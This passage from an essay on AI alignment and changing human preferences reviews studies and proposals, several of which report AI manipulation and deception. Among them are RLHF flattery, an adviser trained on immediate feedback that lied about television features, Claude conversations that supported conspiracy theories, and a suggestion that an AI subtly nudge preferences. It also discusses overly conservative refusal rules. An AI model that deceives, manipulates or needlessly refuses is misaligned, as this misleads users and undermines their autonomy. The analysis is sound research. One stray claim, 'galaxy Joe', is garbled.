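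The 19 points for clips also depend on adding Owen's ratings from before and after the change as though they were on one scale. Pettigrew's weighted averages do the same. The ratings may also be insincere. If Owen foresaw the change, he could rate clips at −20 to keep them out, and after the change he could raise his rating in reply. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and see no point at which it would stop.

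Final reward rests on the plausible idea that people judge best in retrospect, but it ignores any objection a person had before the AI changed their preferences. In Bob's case, an AI that maximises final reward will convert him even if it has only one step to act. Carroll and colleagues see a similarity to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI's answers and the AI learns to produce answers like those they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so the AI can be rewarded for flattering them or hiding information from them.

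### Objectives that hold the person in place

Under initial reward, an AI gets no credit for making Owen easier to please, but his later views don't count either, however he comes to hold them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what Charlie wants at the outset and train it to maximise reward by that standard. If Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

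An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can still change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI maximising initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he now rates each step −10. It would do the same under privileged reward if the designer picked the ambitious Derek's ratings, and under natural shifts reward, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

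Natural shifts reward allows for the ways people change by themselves. If Charlie would have come to question his habits of thought anyway, those later doubts count. But a therapist is supposed to help people change in ways they wouldn't have managed alone, and an AI with this objective gets no credit for that. Constrained real-time reward is stricter because it rules out every policy that alters how the person's preferences develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves doing nothing as the only option.

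"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" classes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a form of privileged reward, in which the AI judges every outcome by the preferences a person has in one chosen state. The paper finds nothing wrong with this approach if the designer picks a state that leads to good behaviour. Philosophers who idealise preferences have been trying to work out how to pick that state, and the paper's formal model doesn't help the designer do so.

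ParetoUD, their own proposal, is meant to avoid picking one preference state. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if its expected total is at least as high as that of inaction on every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI looks for one that it can't improve for any preference state without making it worse for another. For Owen, clips raise the total from 3 to 27 on his altered ratings but lower it from 15 to 3 on his initial ratings, so they fail. Even one evening of clips would lower the total on his initial ratings by 4 points, so the app can only show news.

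This rule gives every reachable version of Owen a veto over departures from inaction, so its verdict depends heavily on what counts as inaction. If the app already shows clips unless somebody intervenes, switching to news would lower the total, as measured by Owen's altered ratings, from 27 to 3, and the same rule would keep him on clips.

More persuasive AI systems also face more vetoes, because they can bring people into more preference states. Suppose an app could remind a woman to take her blood-pressure tablets, but could also talk her into distrusting medicine. Under ParetoUD, her possible distrust can block the reminders, even though she has never distrusted medicine and the app has no plan to persuade her. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative. They add that if nothing an AI could do is unambiguously good, its designers may want to ask whether to build it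 at all.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err towards undesirable influence or are too risk-averse. They base this on a handful of invented examples, judging for themselves which outcomes are desirable, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree. Such examples can prove that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in practice. Someone may also propose a ninth objective that does better.

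A pair of examples suggests that the difficulty would remain. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she gives −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then gives 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same numbers. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but at least consider nudging Diana, and no objective that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

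A defender of formal objectives can reply that Carroll and colleagues' model is incomplete. They acknowledge that it gives people no direct way to rate changes in their own preferences. Adding such ratings would distinguish Diana, who may have wanted for years to be fitter, from Bob, who never wanted to believe in conspiracies. It would not distinguish Diana from a willing addict who approves of his craving, so the designer would still have to decide whose approval of a change counts.

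Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and write down everything relevant to cases like these. A designer can choose a separate objective for each toy example, but a social media feed influences its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics at once, so one objective would have to handle them all acceptably. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

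### Endorsement from the final state, within limits

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. In their view, AI systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, and such influence isn't bad in itself. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. They describe her preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to abstract values, and they set out five limits:

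- Reflective endorsement: looking back from her final preference state, the person must not be too dissatisfied with how things went, compared with an available alternative.
- Inner coherence: the AI must not cause too much conflict between the layers of her preferences over time.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far, or too fast, from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
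- Epistemic integrity: the AI must not make her more mistaken about the facts on which her preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The first limit uses a version of final reward as a minimum standard instead of a target. By itself, it would not protect Owen, because both policies pass. After three evenings of clips, he values what he watched at 27 and the news he missed at 3, so he has no complaint. After three evenings of news, he values what he watched at 15 and the clips he missed at 3, so again he has no complaint. Carlsmith made the same objection to procedures that need only the approval of the people who have been through them.

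Bounded influence can exclude clips if its limits are strict enough. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between the person's expected preferences and those she would have had under the baseline. Suppose the baseline is news and the distance between Owen's initial and altered states is 1. Clips every evening put him at a distance of 1 before the second evening, before the third and after the third, for a total of 3. The app can't show him clips every evening if the total is capped at 2, but it can if the cap is 3 and a single step may move him by 1.

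The other limits help less in Owen's case. Epistemic integrity doesn't exclude clips that contain no falsehoods. Inner coherence might exclude them if Owen still values being well informed while he craves clips, but if clips also erode that value, the conflict disappears. Kanwal and Tran say that a person in conflict may need to revise a practical goal so that it supports her deeper commitments again. But their suggested measures of conflict are symmetrical, so the score improves just as much if her commitments change to fit her cravings.

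When an AI changes someone a great deal, these limits largely replace the test of endorsement from the final state. The altered Owen's approval of the clips makes no difference, whether the influence limit excludes them or is loose enough to allow them. The test is more useful when preferences barely change. A woman who lets an assistant fill her calendar may wish, three months later, that she had kept her Fridays free. Her priorities are much the same as before, so her complaint is good evidence that the schedule was a mistake. In cases like hers, the influence limit repairs the test by ensuring that the person looking back still resembles the one who began.

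Much then depends on the baseline. A tutor who teaches a pupil to love geometry may change her preferences as much as a feed that makes her crave video clips. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. That would allow the love of geometry, but only because the designer has already decided that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

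They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If Owen is already hooked on clips when he starts using the app, weaning him off them uses up the app's allowance for influencing him. Yudkowsky's reply about heroin similarly protects whatever values a person has when the AI first studies them.

Subjectivists would also object that the well-being Kanwal and Tran want the AI to estimate includes objective dimensions of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, so it does not depend only on what the person wants. Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch and report no experiments. They leave open the baseline, the measures of distance and conflict, and how much of each to tolerate, and they say that these choices involve value judgements.

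### Feedback after the outcome

Retrospective judgement works much better when the AI has misled someone without changing what she wants. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI advisers that learn from their customers' satisfaction. A customer who rates an adviser at the end of a chat has to guess how her purchase will turn out, and the adviser can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues call this judging by foresight. They proposed simulating what happens after the chat before collecting the rating, so that it is based on hindsight.

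In their main experiment, a chatbot helped a simulated customer shop. For each product, such as a television, there were three options with different prices and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. The customer then bought one of the three or nothing. Liang and colleagues measured the true value of the outcome as follows:

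- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying something that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1.
- Buying something that did meet it scored the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid.

A customer who needed an 8K screen and paid £800 for one when another cost £600 would score 0.75. Customers also rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, predicted the outcomes and judged the service. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course) and kept another 1,200 examples for testing.

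When the shopping adviser was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true value fell, eventually below zero, meaning that the simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the adviser claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the adviser said that none of the televisions met the requirement. The restaurant and course tasks showed a similar contrast. Most of this evidence comes from simulated customers, but in an online study by Liang and colleagues, human participants also did better and were more satisfied with the advisers trained on hindsight feedback.

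This can help even if the predicted outcomes are inaccurate. The chatbot's words don't affect the prediction of what a purchase will be like, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Exaggeration can still sell the television, but the customer gives her rating after seeing what she bought.

All this supports later judgement only when the person's preferences stay the same. In the mathematics behind the method, the customer's preferences are fixed from the chat to the outcome. She wanted an 8K screen all along, and with hindsight she knows that she didn't get one. This corrects a mistaken belief, as finding out about the petrol does for Williams's gin drinker, but it gives no reason to defer to a later self with different desires. Owen's ratings after three evenings of clips also come with hindsight, and they favour clips by 27 to 3.

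The distinction also explains why Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as too retrospective while Liang and colleagues treat it as too early. People rate an answer after it has had a chance to influence them but before they have lived with its consequences. Waiting for the consequences deals with false promises but not with influence on what people want, and it may even give that influence longer to work.

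### Approval and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both problems in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest, so that nobody had to read users' messages without permission. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one severity level of a human's.

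Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it moves a user towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or actions that don't fit her values. A user's authentic values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. For instance, they looked for cases where the assistant confirmed a delusion, passed judgement on a user's partner or wrote the user's private messages.

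Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was true for every kind of disempowerment potential. Training a model on these ratings alone might therefore make the problem worse. But Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings could also reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, which anyone who wants to respect users' own preferences can't simply dismiss.

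Developers don't normally train directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the team also tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people would prefer and provides the reward in training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common.

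Users' ratings were well below average when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred, where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. Some had sent Claude-drafted messages to partners, relatives or people they were dating, then came back to say that they immediately regretted it or that the words hadn't sounded like them.

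The study compares different conversations and doesn't follow anyone from approval at the time to later regret, though the results look like that pattern. Each thumb applies to a whole conversation. Graders also used expressions of regret to help identify these cases, so we would expect some of the low approval from the selection alone. Signs of actual harm to actions appeared in only 0.018% of the December conversations. Sharma and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher, because people who regret a message may never go back and tell the assistant.

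The definition of harm also requires choosing among desires. Sharma and colleagues define someone's values as the deeper principles that guide her across many situations, not shallow preferences that apply to only one. A user who asks for a finished break-up message wants it now, but on this definition that desire doesn't settle whether sending it fits her values. Her later regret seems to confirm that sending it didn't fit them. But regret can mislead, since she might feel it only because her partner was angry and still have been right to leave.

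Users who came to hold false beliefs mostly had no regrets. Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, users had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had supported, which led some to end relationships or send confrontational messages. Most continued to believe the theories. Among rated conversations, those with these signs received more thumbs up than average, just as Bob would have given the AI a thumbs up once it had converted him.

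These users' beliefs were false, so a designer can object to what happened to them without deciding which of their desires count. Epistemic integrity, or any requirement that people judge with accurate information, would apply to their case. Neither would apply to a user who changed what she wanted without believing anything false. If she was content with the change, a designer could not detect it from her ratings.

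## How do methods for eliciting considered values choose among desires?

Because users' ratings can hide changes in what they want, some researchers have proposed building systems around alternatives such as a person's preferences about her own preferences, or the values that people consider wisest. Collecting and combining these requires further decisions about which desires count.

### Six things an AI could serve

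Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished six things that designers might align an AI with. If Tomas tells his AI assistant, "Get rid of Friday's meeting," the assistant might handle the request differently depending on which of these it was aligned with.

| Target | What the AI does, on Gabriel's definition | What happens to the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Tomas tells it to do | It deletes the calendar entry and tells nobody |
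| Expressed intentions | What he intends it to do | It also sends his apologies |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows he prefers | It declines all his Friday meetings, because he has skipped most of them |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | It keeps the meeting, because his pay is on the agenda and he doesn't know |
| Interests | What is objectively best for him | It declines, because he is ill and needs rest |
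| Values | What it morally ought to do, as he or his society defines this | It keeps the meeting, because he promised to speak up for a colleague |

Gabriel finds problems with the first five. An AI that follows instructions can take them too literally, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. People's behaviour reveals preferences that hurt them, preferences about how others should live, and preferences they have adapted to deprivation. Informed preferences avoid some of these errors, but can still include a wish to harm oneself or others. Serving people's interests would avoid much of that harm, but it may be in someone's interest to steal.

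He therefore favours principles that combine direction from the user with limits on what the AI may do. He thinks designers need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they don't need to find the true moral theory first. People would be endorsing rules for an AI rather than their own desires, and somebody would still have to decide whose endorsement is needed.

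Gabriel also points out that many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. A standard model of choice, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, shows why. In this model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is how much she values the option and β is how reliably she picks what she values. If Mei is choosing between cake and salad, the probability that she picks cake is

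1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_cake − U_salad))).

If she values cake by 1 more than salad and β is 1, she picks cake about 73% of the time. If she values salad by 1 more and β is −1, so that she tends to pick what she values less, she still picks cake about 73% of the time. We can't tell which is true from a record of her lunches. The second assumption would be odd for lunch, but an addict might say something similar about his drug. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't remove the ambiguity. A designer therefore has to assume something about which choices are mistakes before an AI can learn preferences from someone's choices.

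### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind that result, proposed a research programme to make such assumptions explicit. He starts from "partial preferences", which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, made within a person's mental model of a situation. For example, a woman crossing a dark car park may briefly think that she would rather have company. An AI would identify her judgements, including many she would make only in hypothetical situations, and combine them into one utility function, which scores every way the world could go.

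In the synthesis, the AI adds up basic preferences about the world according to their weights. Preferences about preferences, or meta-preferences, can change those weights, and preferences about the whole method guide its design. The synthesis also corrects for false beliefs. If a woman wants to date a man because she thinks it would make her happy and respected, the AI counts happiness and respect as what she wants, and steers her away from him if dating him wouldn't bring them.

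In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the AI sorts preferences into levels and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. The number of levels can therefore change the result. For example, Daniel wants another glass of wine, wishes this desire didn't move him, and also wishes that his prim attitude to drink influenced him less. Suppose the wine has a weight of 8, getting his friend home safely has a weight of 5, and a meta-preference against a desire halves the weight of that desire.

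- If the designer includes only the second level, Daniel's prim attitude cuts the weight of the wine to 4, and he stops drinking.
- If the designer includes the third level too, the wish to be less prim first halves the effect of the prim attitude. The wine then loses only a quarter of its weight, keeps 6, and wins.

A designer who agreed with Watson that second-order desires are just more desires would instead add them to one side or the other, without letting them change any weights.

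Armstrong notes that meta-preferences can also apply to themselves. A wish for a simple moral system could reinforce itself because it is itself simple, while a wish for complex values could undermine itself for the same reason. He therefore fixes an initial method of synthesis and lets meta-preferences modify it only in specified ways. This prevents a regress, but only because the designer decides how much a person's views about her own desires can change the method.

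Armstrong openly describes his method as constructing preferences rather than learning them. One commenter inferred that once designers have specified the procedure and the model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain to check the result against. As a safeguard, Armstrong requires the outcome to stay safe under different reasonable versions of the synthesis. For example, an AI might consider ending all close human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argues that a clever AI would notice how many of people's preferences plainly oppose this. The safeguard helps against disasters of that kind, but it won't settle what Daniel should do, because both versions of his synthesis look reasonable.

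It is less clear how Daniel could contest the result. Armstrong expects that people may reject an account of their true preferences because it came from a machine. He thought that designers who were confident the synthesis was safe might want the AI to nudge people's preferences subtly towards it. A commenter replied that people should be free to alter the synthesis, and would trust the AI less if they discovered the manipulation. The commenter seems right, especially by Armstrong's standards, since Daniel's refusal to let a machine define his preferences is a preference about his preferences, and such preferences are supposed to have a special role.

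### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, give participants more of a say. They don't ask people which answers they like or which policies they support. In their process, called moral graph elicitation, people describe the values they choose by and then judge which values are wiser than others. It works as follows:

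1. Each participant picks one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. The others are about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework and the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.
2. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, interviews the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If she answers with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks what good thing the rule protects, or how she has made similar choices herself.
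3. It summarises her answers on a "values card", which lists what she pays attention to when she chooses by that value. The card leaves out anything merely instrumental. If she is choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, its opening hours don't belong on the card, but whether they could talk intimately there does. She can edit the card until she is satisfied with it.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person became wiser.
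5. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The arrows and values form the moral graph.

A value counts as wiser if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that context. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against other concerns. In one part of the graph, for instance, participants thought it wiser for a chatbot to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints.

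Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within about 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented. After seeing one value that others judged wiser than theirs and one that others judged less wise, 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

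These figures are impressive for questions chosen to be divisive. They are good evidence that people accept the process, but weaker evidence that the top values are wiser. Some of the agreement may also arise because a values card can't express every desire. A participant who wants the state to ban abortion can say on a card that the girl should talk to people with more life experience, but the card leaves out the wish for a ban, which the participant may care about just as much. Klingefjord and colleagues think that slogans often hide values that don't conflict, and participants who began with ideological statements were no less likely to feel that their card expressed what they cared about. But the format still excludes some desires before participants compare values.

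Which value comes first also depends on the ranking method. Suppose 60 people judge that listening is wiser than lecturing, and 20 judge that asking questions is wiser than listening. Listening wins if we count votes. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links they receive. PageRank passes the support for listening on to asking questions, which therefore comes first.

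They argue that this brings out expertise without anyone having to name the experts. As they added more participants' judgements, the value "Informed Autonomy" rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by votes. It was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion, appearing in 22% of the 60 conversations with them. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question. The researchers also had to decide that having faced the choice made someone an expert on it.

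GPT-4's role is the most questionable, because it is prompted to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A skilled writer could move readers with a story in which Vera, who wishes she were ruthless, learns that kindness has held her back. If GPT-4 wrote stories in both directions and participants approved of whichever they read, the graph would contain many cycles, in which each value is judged wiser than the one before and the first is judged wiser than the last. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small cycle, which is reassuring if participants did see changes in both directions. They acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people, and suggest that future work use real changes of mind from users' conversations.

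An outsider can trace any winning value back to the participants who contributed it, which is hard to do with ratings. Participants can answer yes, no or not sure to the stories they see, but they can't challenge the definition of wisdom or the use of PageRank. The researchers ignored the arrows in the circle and left about 4% of conflicts unresolved so that a model could use its discretion. They had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the study shows how people judge values but not how an AI would use them.

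Klingefjord and colleagues present their approach as easier to inspect than coherent extrapolated volition, because it records what people care about now instead of having an AI simulate what they would want. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and arrows for people to check. People would then be approving changes that the AI had both chosen and explained, so they would have even more reason to worry about persuasive stories.

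### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the basic target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. They also find it unclear what it means to align an AI with one person if her preferences change or differ from one context to another. They propose instead to hold each AI to standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a relevant stake would negotiate and agree on.

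For example, Alice might ask for help with eating healthily and later want fast food. A food delivery app should probably take her order, while a dietary coach should remind her of what she said and ask whether she has changed her mind. Each system's role determines how it should respond, so neither has to work out which desire is more truly hers.

The system's role may depend on an earlier desire, though. If Alice signed up for a coach because she wanted to eat well, that desire determines how the system treats her wish for a burger. The case of a general-purpose assistant is harder, because it can both coach and order food. Tan and colleagues would align it with the ideal of a good assistant, but people who accept that ideal may disagree about whether a good assistant orders the burger. The people who negotiate the standard then decide how much Alice's earlier request counts.

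A subjectivist could accept this as an account of what others should do on Alice's behalf, without treating the agreed standard as a theory of what is good for her. Critics can also object by asking for a change to the rules for dietary coaches, without having to show that anybody's preferences are defective. But Alice may have little influence on the negotiation, and someone has to decide who has a relevant stake. Tan and colleagues offer a broad research agenda and don't make a decisive case for any one procedure.

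They also criticise the way developers collect judgements. A person who compares two replies may be asked only which she prefers, and her answer can combine her judgements of how honest, useful and pleasant each reply is. If developers asked her to judge honesty separately, they would learn more about why she chose the reply, but they would have to choose which qualities to ask about.

### Standards that no desire can override

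People might also agree on bad standards. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, worry that a negotiation among people with harmful values would end up endorsing those values. They propose a fixed floor of four standards, which no user, majority or idealised version of humanity could override:

- Competence is the objective. The AI should solve the user's actual problem, and designers should judge it by results where they can, not by the user's approval.
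- Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints on how it does so. If no answer meets all three, the AI declines to help.

An AI following these rules could write a persuasive sales pitch, but it couldn't invent a customer's testimonial. It also couldn't tell a runner that her chances are better than they are, even if this would make her train harder. Coherent extrapolated volition would allow such a lie if idealised humanity would approve of it, but Kazeev and Phan would still forbid it. Beyond these minimum rules, they leave people free to disagree, for instance about how to weigh family duties against a career.

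They justify the floor by its usefulness. They claim that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules are necessary for achieving almost any set of goals, and compare these four things to Rawls's primary goods, which a person wants whatever else she wants. If that is right, designers could choose the floor without favouring anybody's desires.

The claim is most convincing for accuracy and competence. A botanist, a gambler and a general all do better with a capable assistant that gets its facts right. But a sadist does too, so these two standards do little to exclude cruelty.

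Honesty is different, because it helps the listener more reliably than the speaker. A landlord with a damp flat to let may want an AI that tells him the truth and misleads his tenants. Even the listener doesn't always benefit. Kazeev and Phan accept that exaggeration can help a runner train for a marathon, and that honesty and lawfulness are not guaranteed to follow from people's idealised wishes. If honesty were justified only by its usefulness for the runner's goals, the AI should make an exception for her. They could reply that people need to be able to trust an assistant in general, and that exceptions would destroy this trust. This is a good argument for a strict rule, but it depends on what most people gain from the rule over time, and the landlord would still prefer an exception for himself.

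Lawfulness is the hardest of the four to justify in this way. Kazeev and Phan use the word to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone, which helps large societies cooperate. They argue that many people's values conflict with this, and cite a survey in which about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through connections is common. But people can report that a practice is common and still hate it. The survey also found that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable, which is better evidence of a conflict.

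Suppose a graduate in one of these countries needs her uncle to phone an employer, because the other candidates' uncles will. If her AI refuses to help arrange the call, she may lose the job, so the refusal doesn't serve her own goal. Kazeev and Phan can argue that everyone would be better off if nobody used connections. They may well be right, but that argument is about the common good rather than her goal.

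They don't think AI systems must help enforce every statute, and they cite a report that 67 countries criminalise consensual same-sex activity. If a couple in one of these countries asks how to keep the police from finding out about their relationship, someone must decide whether such a prosecution is legitimate before the rule against helping people evade "legitimate adjudication" can settle the matter. Asking what is useful for almost any goal can't settle it either, because the couple and the prosecutor have opposite goals.

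The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan expect. They suggest that such commitments keep an AI from endorsing domestic violence, but by their own figures parents may lawfully hit their children at home in over 130 jurisdictions. An honest AI could describe the evidence of harm and then help a parent who still wanted to hit their child. To justify refusing, the designer would have to claim that the child's welfare matters more than the parent's wish, and none of the four standards includes that claim.

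The floor also doesn't determine which of Alice's desires should count. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as a good result, but Alice has two goals, and an AI could serve either one honestly, lawfully and competently. The floor would have stopped the shopping chatbot from lying about televisions, but it would not stop Owen's app from making him crave short clips that contain no falsehoods.

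In this scheme, designers choose this floor of standards beforehand, and users can't suspend it during a conversation. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They also let deployers relax the floor where an overly scrupulous assistant would lose its users. That concession is realistic, but it gives commercial pressure some influence over which requests an AI refuses.

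### What developers write and what models do

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes its intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Joe Carlsmith, who invented galaxy Joe, is one of the two lead authors. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that the document plays a crucial role in training. They call it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" and write that other guidance and training should be consistent with it.

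Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution is 84 pages long, is written mainly for Claude, and explains the reasons behind the values. Klingefjord and colleagues had complained that the principles in short constitutions are vague and don't settle which one should prevail in a given case. A longer document with reasons can give more guidance, but the model must still interpret it. Anthropic also credits several Claude models as contributors, so models had some part in writing the norms as well as applying them.

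A developer could set a norm that an AI assistant should let people depend on it only in ways they would endorse on reflection. A shopkeeper who asks for a script to sort her invoices probably doesn't want to learn programming and would be happy to depend on the assistant. A student who asks for a finished essay every week might later wish she had learned to write. The assistant has to guess what each user would endorse, often from a few lines of text and before the user has reflected.

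The student can object that she knows what she wants, but if the norm also tells the assistant to discount hasty wishes, the assistant may treat her objection as another one. The assistant could avoid some of this guesswork by asking whether she wants to learn to write essays or just needs this one finished. She would then choose for herself, although the assistant would still decide when to ask and how to phrase the question. Publishing the norm lets outsiders criticise it too, but they can't easily see how a model applies it in private conversations.

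The constitution sets out Anthropic's intentions, so it isn't evidence of how Claude behaves. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. They promise to be open about where Claude's behaviour differs from it, for example in system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's behaviour in conversations, but these took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they can't show what difference the published text made.

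A more direct test would record what an assistant predicts its users would endorse, then ask the users a few months later. This would reveal the assistant's mistake if a student came to regret not having written her own essays, but it could miss the mistake if she had stopped caring about writing because the assistant always did it for her.
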